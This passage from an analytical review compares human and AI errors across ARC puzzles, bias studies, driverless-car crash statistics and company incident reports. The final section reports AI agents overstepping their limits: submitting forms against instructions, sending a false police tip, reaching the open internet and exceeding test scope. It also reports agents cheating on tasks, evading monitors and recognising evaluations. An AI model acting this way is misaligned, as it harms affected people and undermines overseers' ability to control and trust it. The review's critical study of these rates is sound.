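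The table covers the puzzles with handwritten programs. The models' figures in the last two columns come from 56 puzzles that people and every model setting got wrong at least once, so they are only roughly comparable with the human ones. People and models most often went wrong by relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. They also followed rules that fit some of the examples but not all. Errors of this second kind make up 21 percent of the reconstructed human errors, 20 percent of GPT-OSS's at low effort and 40 percent of Qwen's.

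When GPT-OSS wrote less reasoning, its errors followed simpler rules. Changing the effort setting is an intervention, so this is good evidence that limited effort causes oversimplification in that model. LeGris and colleagues compare it to satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one. Again, they changed the conditions only for the model. Here the matching experiment on people would be easy. Researchers could give some participants one minute per puzzle and others ten, and check whether the hurried ones follow simpler rules.

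### Where the puzzle errors differ

When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones much more often than the last ones (41 versus 17 percent of such errors on the handwritten-program puzzles). We would expect this from somebody who goes through the examples in order, finds a rule and stops checking. GPT-OSS at high effort showed a weaker effect (36 versus 22 percent), and the other three model settings showed no consistent preference for early examples. But as LeGris and colleagues note, puzzle designers may put simple examples first, and a simple rule would then tend to fit those examples whatever order people read them in. Shuffling the examples for both people and models would distinguish between the two explanations.

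The team also trained three classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, using counts of each operation that the reconstructed programs had added or removed. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5 percent of human errors and 10 to 16 percent of the models' errors. People were more likely than the models to skip a single drawing or colouring step.

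The classifiers were best at telling people's errors from those of the two settings that solved fewer puzzles than people, with 68 to 77 percent accuracy. For the two settings that solved more, accuracy was 57 to 63 percent, which is not reliably above chance. This seems to contradict Studdiford and Lupyan, whose strongest models matched people least, but they compared answers to all the questions, while the classifiers were given only errors. A strong model may make few errors and still make humanlike ones. The evidence for this is thin because the stronger settings produced few errors on the shared puzzles (112 for Qwen) and the counts of operations describe those errors only crudely.

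Different puzzles were also hard for people and for models. Success rates on each puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model settings.

A reconstructed program is also only one possible route to an answer, and the typical human error had two possible routes. In the check with mechanically altered programs, the method recovered the known alteration in just under two thirds of cases. In the rest, it usually found a different program with the same output. Two solvers who produce the same wrong grid may therefore have followed different rules. LeGris and colleagues accept that the method doesn't describe how anybody arrived at a rule. They also warn that models from one family, Google's Gemini, proposed the programs and sorted the errors into types, so Gemini's tendencies may have shaped the categories.

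### Four other explanations for a match

Any solver with limited time might settle for a simple or incomplete rule, so the likelihood ratio for this pattern is probably close to 1, and the pattern is weak evidence for a cause specific to people and language models. More detailed matches are better evidence, but they can also arise without a common process. The table lists a test for each of the main alternatives.

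| Alternative explanation | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models copied human errors from text | Train a model on material that doesn't contain the errors | The errors still appear |
| The training data contained the test items | Compare published items with new ones of the same structure | The errors are as common on the new items |
| The items are ambiguous | Have other people judge whether each answer is defensible, then drop disputed items | The match survives on the remaining items |
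| The task permits few wrong answers | Let people and models answer freely, and calculate how often random mistakes would coincide | People and models coincide more often than that |

Passing all four tests would leave a shared cause as a serious possibility, but researchers would still have to find it and change it in both people and models.

Models can copy human behaviour without good reason. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry without understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value. In one version, people preferred 28 units of the first currency to 26 of the second. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this choice isn't evidence of which currency they liked. The models still leaned towards the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as when people had accepted a smaller sum to get it.

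They also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. With no research paper to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 9 percent more weight. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, it gave them 79 percent more weight, even though the paper described the tendency as disproportionate. But the model was instructed to answer using only the information provided, so it may simply have been following that instruction. A separate test without the instruction is more convincing. Both models were more loss-averse after reading a description of loss-averse people than after reading one of people who sought gains, and the number of people described, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

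These experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they can't show what a model absorbed in training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the stage of training at which biases arise. They took two models that had already learned from large collections of text and swapped the data used in the next stage, when models learn to follow instructions. Across 32 biases, the pattern depended more on the original model than on the swapped data, so the main source is the earlier stage. Copying would happen at that stage, but so would any other process that might make a model resemble people.

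*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) comes closer to the test in the table. Researchers trained a model on artificial arithmetic instead of human text, and its internal representations still helped predict how people choose between gambles and between earlier and later payments. Some kinds of resemblance therefore do not require training on human text. However, the researchers compared the representations with human choices after training, and did not show that the model itself would make those choices.

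A model seems unlikely to have copied its wrong answers to Studdiford and Lupyan's questions directly from text, because few people write that soup on a table warms up when somebody turns on the stove. It may instead have learned from text that soup goes with stoves, an association people learn in kitchens. Whether the model's and people's errors then share a cause depends on whether "cause" means where the association came from or how it leads to the wrong answer.

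**Familiar test items.** Well-known psychological tests are especially vulnerable to this problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, apply the scoring schemes and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compared textbook versions of classic experiments with versions that kept the same structure but used invented content. The results varied by effect. For example, one effect grew on the new content, and another never appeared.

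Rewording a test item often doesn't rule out familiarity with its content. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that rewording helps against memorised wording, but that only new material can expose knowledge pieced together from many sources. Familiarity can also hide a resemblance between models and people. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that models retrieve textbook solutions to famous strategic games, while people work them out with limited mental resources. If so, models should start to deviate from the solutions too when the games are unfamiliar, though not necessarily in the same ways as people.

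Studdiford and Lupyan wrote their own questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain their results. The ARC puzzles are public, and so are the correct programs for half of them. Seeing those programs would help a model solve puzzles, but it wouldn't explain why the remaining errors resemble people's. A model could have learned human errors from the published collection of human answers, and only new puzzles would rule that out.

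**Ambiguous items.** Some of the answers that Studdiford and Lupyan scored as correct are debatable. In one question, a wine glass stands on something, Ali bumps it, and the wine spills on the floor. The scored answer is that the glass stood on the floor, but 73 percent of people chose the table, which is just as sensible. In another, a painting to Ali's left moves left, and the scored answer is that it is now on Ali's right. The 70 percent who answered "left" appear to have been correct.

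A model that agrees with people on such questions may share their common sense rather than their errors. The retest can't rule this out, because people who read a question differently from its author will probably do so again. Other questions, including the one about stew, have a clearer right answer, although a reader might reasonably assume the story mentions the stove because someone is about to use it.

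In the ARC study, LeGris and colleagues estimated how often a puzzle was ambiguous by checking whether the program behind a wrong answer also fitted every example. If it did, its rule was arguably as good as the intended one. Such rules accounted for only 1.7 percent of the reconstructed human errors but 6.7 percent of Qwen's, so some "errors" by Qwen, the strongest model, may be unlucky choices between valid rules.

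**Few possible wrong answers.** Each of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions has only one wrong option, so every person or model that gets a question wrong gives the same answer. Their study can show that people and models find the same questions hard, but not that the two would make the same mistakes if they could answer freely. ARC is much better in this respect, because even a grid of nine cells can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways.

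The structure of a puzzle makes some wrong grids far more likely than others. Since one-line changes to the correct program can reproduce a quarter of human errors, a solver that got one step wrong at random would sometimes give the same wrong answer as a person. LeGris and colleagues could use their exhaustive search to calculate how often this would happen, and compare that with how often people and models give the same wrong answer.

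### An argument for different representations

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) argues that people and language models often reach similar results on language tasks by different means. For example, people's ratings of how natural a sentence sounds move towards the middle of the scale if they first read another passage. When Jang and colleagues replaced the passage with a picture, people's ratings shifted little or not at all, but the models' ratings moved towards the middle. The best model's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.89 without pictures, which did not reveal this difference.

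Jang and colleagues suggest that people can set a picture aside when they judge a sentence, while models process the two together. This is plausible, but they infer a process from behaviour, as Studdiford and Lupyan do in their account of people. Researchers could test the claim about models by reducing a model's attention to the picture and checking whether the shift disappears.

Lappin also cites an explanation for why models given worked examples can do better than people on nested sentences. The models have the whole text available, while people must rely on limited memory. This is a good reason to expect different errors when a task strains memory, though people and models can still share other causes of error. The explanation is less relevant to Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, which are only about three short sentences long.

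Lappin concludes that models reason mainly by pattern recognition, partly because they do worse on problems that differ from those in their training. One of the studies behind this conclusion reworded textbook planning problems, and Lappin notes that it did not test people. Without a human comparison, the result can't show that models and people reason differently. People did far worse with stew than with coffee, so by the same standard they would also rely on pattern recognition.

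## Accident records: driverless cars and human drivers

In several American cities, driverless taxis share the streets with human drivers. Crashes involving either are recorded, so driving offers the fullest comparison of people and machines doing the same job outside a laboratory. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, because it publishes how far its driverless cars travel.

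A driver can be in a crash without making an error, for example when someone runs into a car waiting at a red light. Researchers mostly count all of a vehicle's crashes, whoever caused them, because fault is a legal question that is often not settled in the records. The crash rate therefore depends on other people's mistakes as well as the driver's own.

### Counting crashes and miles

The rate in these studies is crashes per mile driven. A count alone can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. But its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may come from new rules rather than better driving, because in June 2025 the federal regulator, the National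 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stopped requiring companies to report many of the most minor contacts.

Before that change, companies had to report almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report much less. About half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a statement from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

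The miles driven by people and by driverless cars are also hard to match. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and operators other than Waymo publish little or none. Government agencies estimate the total miles people drive in an area each year. They break these estimates down by type of road, but usually not by time of day or by whether drivers were sober or drunk. Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company knows exactly when and where its cars drove (*Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026).

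Even careful analysts can compare a driverless fleet with the wrong human crash rate. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's safety website, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, a year in which vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look almost 80 percent worse.

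### Waymo's own results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers, who worked for Waymo, limited the human data to the same places and the same types of vehicle and road. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags than human drivers did. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

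None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers, but some types had too few crashes to tell whether Waymo matched or beat people.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, excluding freeways. The company's website gives these results:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
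|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The human injury rate includes a correction for unreported crashes. If 32 percent go unreported, each reported crash represents 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47 crashes. The correction is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower, rather than 82 percent.

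Waymo also weights the human data towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because denser areas generally have more crashes per mile. It can't do the same for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. Newer cars could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. A comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90 percent fewer than for recent human-driven models. Freeways will need their own comparison as Waymo drives on them more. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, have calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

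### Which crashes a person would have reported

In July 2026, IIHS, which American insurers fund, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, those with a person driving and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car, which left 736 they could assess.

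Teoh and colleagues removed the driverless-car crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They read each company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but were unlikely to count one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

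A total of 159 crashes, or 22 percent, were judged reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 75 percent fewer, so Waymo would pass a non-inferiority test with any sensible margin. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes.

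The result depends heavily on which crashes count. The published figures allow two other calculations, shown in the first and last rows below.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

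The first row isn't a fair comparison because it counts every crash Waymo reported, even minor scrapes, but only the human crashes reported to the police. Still, it shows how a critic could use accurate figures to argue that Waymo's cars crash almost twice as often as human drivers.

The main finding would hold even if the researchers had misjudged many of the crashes. For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, about 139 of the 308 crashes they judged unreportable would have to be reportable. To check their judgements, they searched the records for signs of police involvement and found them for 16 percent of the crashes they had judged unreportable. If 16 percent of the 308 were counted as reportable, Waymo's rate would still be about 44 percent lower than the human rate.

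The threshold for counting a crash matters just as much for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) discusses a study of leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco that didn't rely on police reports and put the human crash rate at one per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. Teoh and colleagues, using police records for the San Francisco area, found a rate of 2.4 per million. Chen and Shladover suspect that the ride-hail figure is too high, partly because some crashes may have been counted twice, but even half of it would be more than ten times the police figure.

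### Why the results differ between cities

Waymo's advantage was large in Phoenix and Los Angeles, smaller in San Francisco and absent in Austin.

| City | Driverless miles, in millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
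| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is of little use because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports an injury crash rate 84 percent below the human rate.

San Francisco is another exception. With 25 crashes, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 4 to 58 percent. The comparison may also have been unfair to Waymo, because its cars drove mostly within the city, while the human figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for injury crashes there is 1.27 per million miles, but Waymo's benchmark, which is weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference, since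 its benchmark would still be about 4.6 without it. The choice of streets probably explains much of the rest, although the two benchmarks also cover different years.

The comparison may have favoured Waymo in Phoenix. Arizona drivers must report crashes that cause more than $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human count in Phoenix may include more minor crashes. The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

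Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than people and 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes, though the second figure is based on only four Waymo crashes. They were in no fatal crashes during the study, but that is weak evidence because, at the human rate, we would expect only about one in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be almost three times the human one. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

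### Comparing kinds of crash without the miles

These rates apply only to Waymo. Chen and Shladover compared early driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. They found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than the Uber drivers, while those of Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had more. They considered the samples too small for a firm conclusion. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that we still can't say whether the industry as a whole is safer than human drivers.

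Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the problem of missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that automated systems and people have, rather than how often they crash. This shifts the comparison from error rates towards failure modes, though a crash type describes how the vehicles collided, not what triggered the mistake. Jang compared 828 automated-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. Most of the analysis covers the 576 automated-driving crashes with no driver on board, 79 percent of which involved Waymo vehicles.

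A language model sorted the companies' descriptions into crash types. To account for the difference in reporting, Jang used two definitions of a reportable crash. One required an injury above a set level of severity, a deployed airbag or a tow. For the other, the language model applied written rules to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and graded each crash "yes", "maybe" or "no". Jang varied both definitions and accepted a difference only if it held under every version.

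Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, both made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Depending on the definition, the driverless share was 23 to 46 percent of the human share for turning crashes and 19 to 56 percent for single-vehicle crashes. The single-vehicle finding agrees with Teoh and colleagues' results, because if single-vehicle crashes fall by 85 percent and all crashes by 68 percent, the single-vehicle share falls by about half.

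The finding about single-vehicle crashes is more secure than the one about turning crashes. The language model's crash types matched the official data only 74 percent of the time, but it tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, and correcting this makes the difference between driverless cars and human drivers larger. Jang couldn't check the turning crashes directly, but set a rough upper limit by counting every collision in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. By that count, the driverless share was still below the human share in the basic comparison, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

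Even if the difference were well established, its cause would still be unclear. Driverless cars may judge gaps in traffic better than people do, or their routes may include fewer left turns across traffic. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of these turns people and driverless cars make, so that they could compare crashes per turn.

### Who runs into whom

An ordinary rear-end crash between two cars involves one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles across all human drivers is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.23. The driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them.

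This method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times a car gets struck as a substitute for its mileage. It assumes that a car's chance of getting struck depends only on how much it drives. If driverless cars brake abruptly and get struck more often as a result, their ratio of striking to being struck will be low even if they strike other cars as often as people do.

Researchers can test that assumption with crash rates per mile, at least for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, though the interval for that figure barely includes zero difference. The low ratio therefore doesn't seem to come from Waymo's cars being hit from behind more often.

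Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, notes that other vehicles struck California's automated cars from behind in 73 percent of their crashes in autonomous mode. This high share could mean that the automated cars are struck from behind unusually often or that they rarely crash in any other way.

Waymo's recent results show that the mix of crash types can be misleading about how often crashes happen. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for people, yet Waymo has 48 percent fewer of them per mile than people do. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash are even further below the human rates. A fleet that had twice as many crashes of every kind as people would have the same mix as people. Jang's results can show how driverless crashes differ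 from human ones, but not which group crashes more.

The companies' descriptions can also affect the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, which read only the descriptions, classified seven of them the same way. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on the recorded points of contact.

### Tow trucks and empty cars

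A tow usually suggests serious damage, but fleet operators also tow cars that can't continue driving themselves, for instance after a light knock to a sensor. In 791 of the 2,450 crashes in Jang's full collection, only the automated car needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. If tows reflected damage alone, we would expect the reverse, because the automated car is usually the one struck, often while standing still.

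When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the driverless group. The apparent problem with reversing came from the way companies recover their cars.

Empty cars also skew comparisons of injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while about half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This adjustment is imperfect because cars with passengers may take different routes at different times from empty ones.

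Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. Having nobody inside to get hurt is an advantage if a city wants to know how many people are injured, but it doesn't show researchers whether the software drives better than people. Waymo argues that empty cars can't explain most of its results, because its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from better driving.

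### Tesla's mismatched comparison

From 2018 to 2023, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a person has to supervise it constantly, so its crash rate describes a person and a machine working together. Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that before November 2022, people used this kind of assistance almost exclusively on freeways. They drove without it on every kind of road.

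A difference in road type alone can produce a large gap in crash rates. Suppose a driver has 30 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 90 on other roads, with or without Autopilot. The driver uses Autopilot only on freeways, and does a quarter of the remaining driving on freeways and three quarters on other roads. The crash rate is then 30 with Autopilot and 75 without it, so Autopilot appears to prevent 60 percent of crashes even though it prevents none.

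An earlier paper, *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023), adjusted Tesla's crash rates for the mix of roads and drivers' ages. It used a study of people driving the same model of car to estimate the mix of roads, and surveys of owners to account for age.

Tesla also changed what it compared Autopilot with. For the first quarter of 2021, it originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 48.8 with only other safety features such as automatic braking, and 102.2 with neither. In January 2023, it replaced these figures with 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without. Autopilot's crash rate had been about half the rate for Teslas with only other safety features, but now it appeared to be about a fifth of the rate for all other Tesla driving.

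Goodall found this surprising. Automatic braking is on by default in Teslas, so most driving without Autopilot should have been in the middle group, and the combined rate should have been close to 48.8. He considered several explanations, including different definitions and missing data, but couldn't choose between them from the published figures.

### Which driver should be the standard

Teoh and colleagues and Waymo both compare driverless cars with the average of all human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right standard for predicting how the number of crashes would change if driverless miles replaced a typical mix of human miles. But as Teoh and colleagues note, it doesn't show that a car is "safe", and it doesn't measure how well people could drive.

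A sober and attentive driver is a more demanding standard. Chen and Shladover describe a proposal to decide legal liability by asking whether such a driver would have avoided the crash. In some of its research, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. A crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, and the same person may drift in and out of it during one trip.

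We can still estimate how much the choice could matter. Suppose impaired and distracted driving makes up 10 percent of miles and causes half of all crashes. The crash rate for the other 90 percent of miles would then be 4.06 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.26 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be 43 percent below that rate, compared with 68 percent below the average. Its advantage would disappear if the impaired and distracted miles accounted for about 72 percent of all crashes.

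The third candidate is the driver the machine replaces. For a robotaxi, that may be a professional driver, such as the Uber drivers in Chen and Shladover's comparison. The Uber data came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic, because Uber and Lyft withheld much of the detail from their 2021 reports. A robotaxi may also replace a passenger's own driving, and a passenger who has been drinking would have driven much worse than average.

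A comparison with private cars should also account for the miles a robotaxi drives empty. Suppose it drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, it has 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger. That is only 37 percent fewer than the average human driver's 4.06, although the robotaxi's crash rate per mile driven is unchanged. A human taxi driver also covers empty miles between passengers, so the adjustment would be smaller for a robotaxi that replaces a taxi. Waymo doesn't publish separate mileage for its empty cars, so outside researchers can't yet make this calculation with real figures.

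## Incident reports, company studies and peer review

Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. For most other work that AI systems do, the public has only incident reports, with no record of how often nothing went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, disclosed many cases in which AI agents did things that nobody had authorised, often during testing. These reports can't establish how badly the models behave, though some readers took them as a measure of it, nor could they support a reply that the models are no worse than employees, who also break rules.

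### What one case can establish

In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Many people have submitted forms too early for the same reason.

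The case proves that the model can submit a form too early, and one person's memory of doing the same proves that people can too. But the case doesn't show how often the model makes this mistake, or whether people make it more often.

A detailed case can also suggest a test. In this one, a form was submitted too early, apparently because an expected confirmation page was missing. Researchers could give people and models the same forms, with and without that page, and count how often each group submits too early.

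### Nineteen cases out of an unknown number

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if those cases came from a million tasks, and about one in 53 million if they came from a billion.

The number of published cases also differs from the number of errors. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one case that covers 27 altered summaries and another that involves many copies of a model. An error appears on the list only if somebody detects it and OpenAI decides to publish it. Nobody outside the company knows what share of errors it detects or publishes, but if it detected half of them and published a tenth of those, 19 cases would represent 380 events.

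When choosing which incidents to report, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions. That is a sensible way to choose cases for researchers to learn from, but common errors are less likely to be reported once they are familiar. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI defended leaving out one episode partly because it resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. The company warns that its reports don't reflect how often such behaviour occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

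Companies can take months to detect an incident. The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and it didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website, and Anthropic found out 72 days later. A list of incidents will therefore tend to include too few recent ones, which could look like an improvement. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will also have more to disclose. Anthropic described only the cases it had "identified to date", as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

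Even an error rate can mislead if most of the activity counted gave the model no opportunity to make the error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search found four models that had reached the open internet, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. But all four came from tests built by one outside partner, where a setup mistake left the models online after they had been told they were in a simulation. The relevant denominator is the number of runs with a live connection, which is probably a tiny fraction of 481 million.

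The figure is very different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent. The rate doesn't represent ordinary use, because the model was working on a hacking challenge without the safeguards of released products. But it does apply to a stated set of conditions, and no such rate can be calculated from the list of 19 cases.

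The companies' disclosures include none of the equivalent data about people that a comparison would need, such as how often security contractors with the same access exceed their instructions.

### Cheating rates without a human comparison

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent. Because the models faced the same scenarios, these rates can be used to compare them, unlike incident lists.

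TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, since agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that gets 20 chances a day and cheats on 0.8 percent of them would cheat about once every six days.

The tracker has no human results, so it can't show whether people would cheat in more or less than 0.8 percent of attempts. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 375 independent human attempts without any cheating to show that people cheat less often than that. Fifteen people who each attempted all 25 scenarios would produce 375 attempts, but those attempts would not be independent.

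Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers detect it. In its study of cheating, AISI had a language model read each agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cheats. NIST likewise says its figures show what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model. If a monitor misses one cheat in five, a measured rate of 4 percent means a true rate of 5 percent. The same monitor would probably miss more human cheating, because people don't leave a written record of their reasoning. A fair comparison would need a method that works equally well on people and AI systems, such as checking only the finished work.

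A fall in the measured rate of cheating can mean that models cheat less or that more of their cheating goes undetected. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), citing AISI's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

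This alone doesn't show that the model could tell a test from real work, because a model that raised the question everywhere would also score 96 percent. It also doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57 to 84 percent of test attempts and 5 to 24 percent of real cases.

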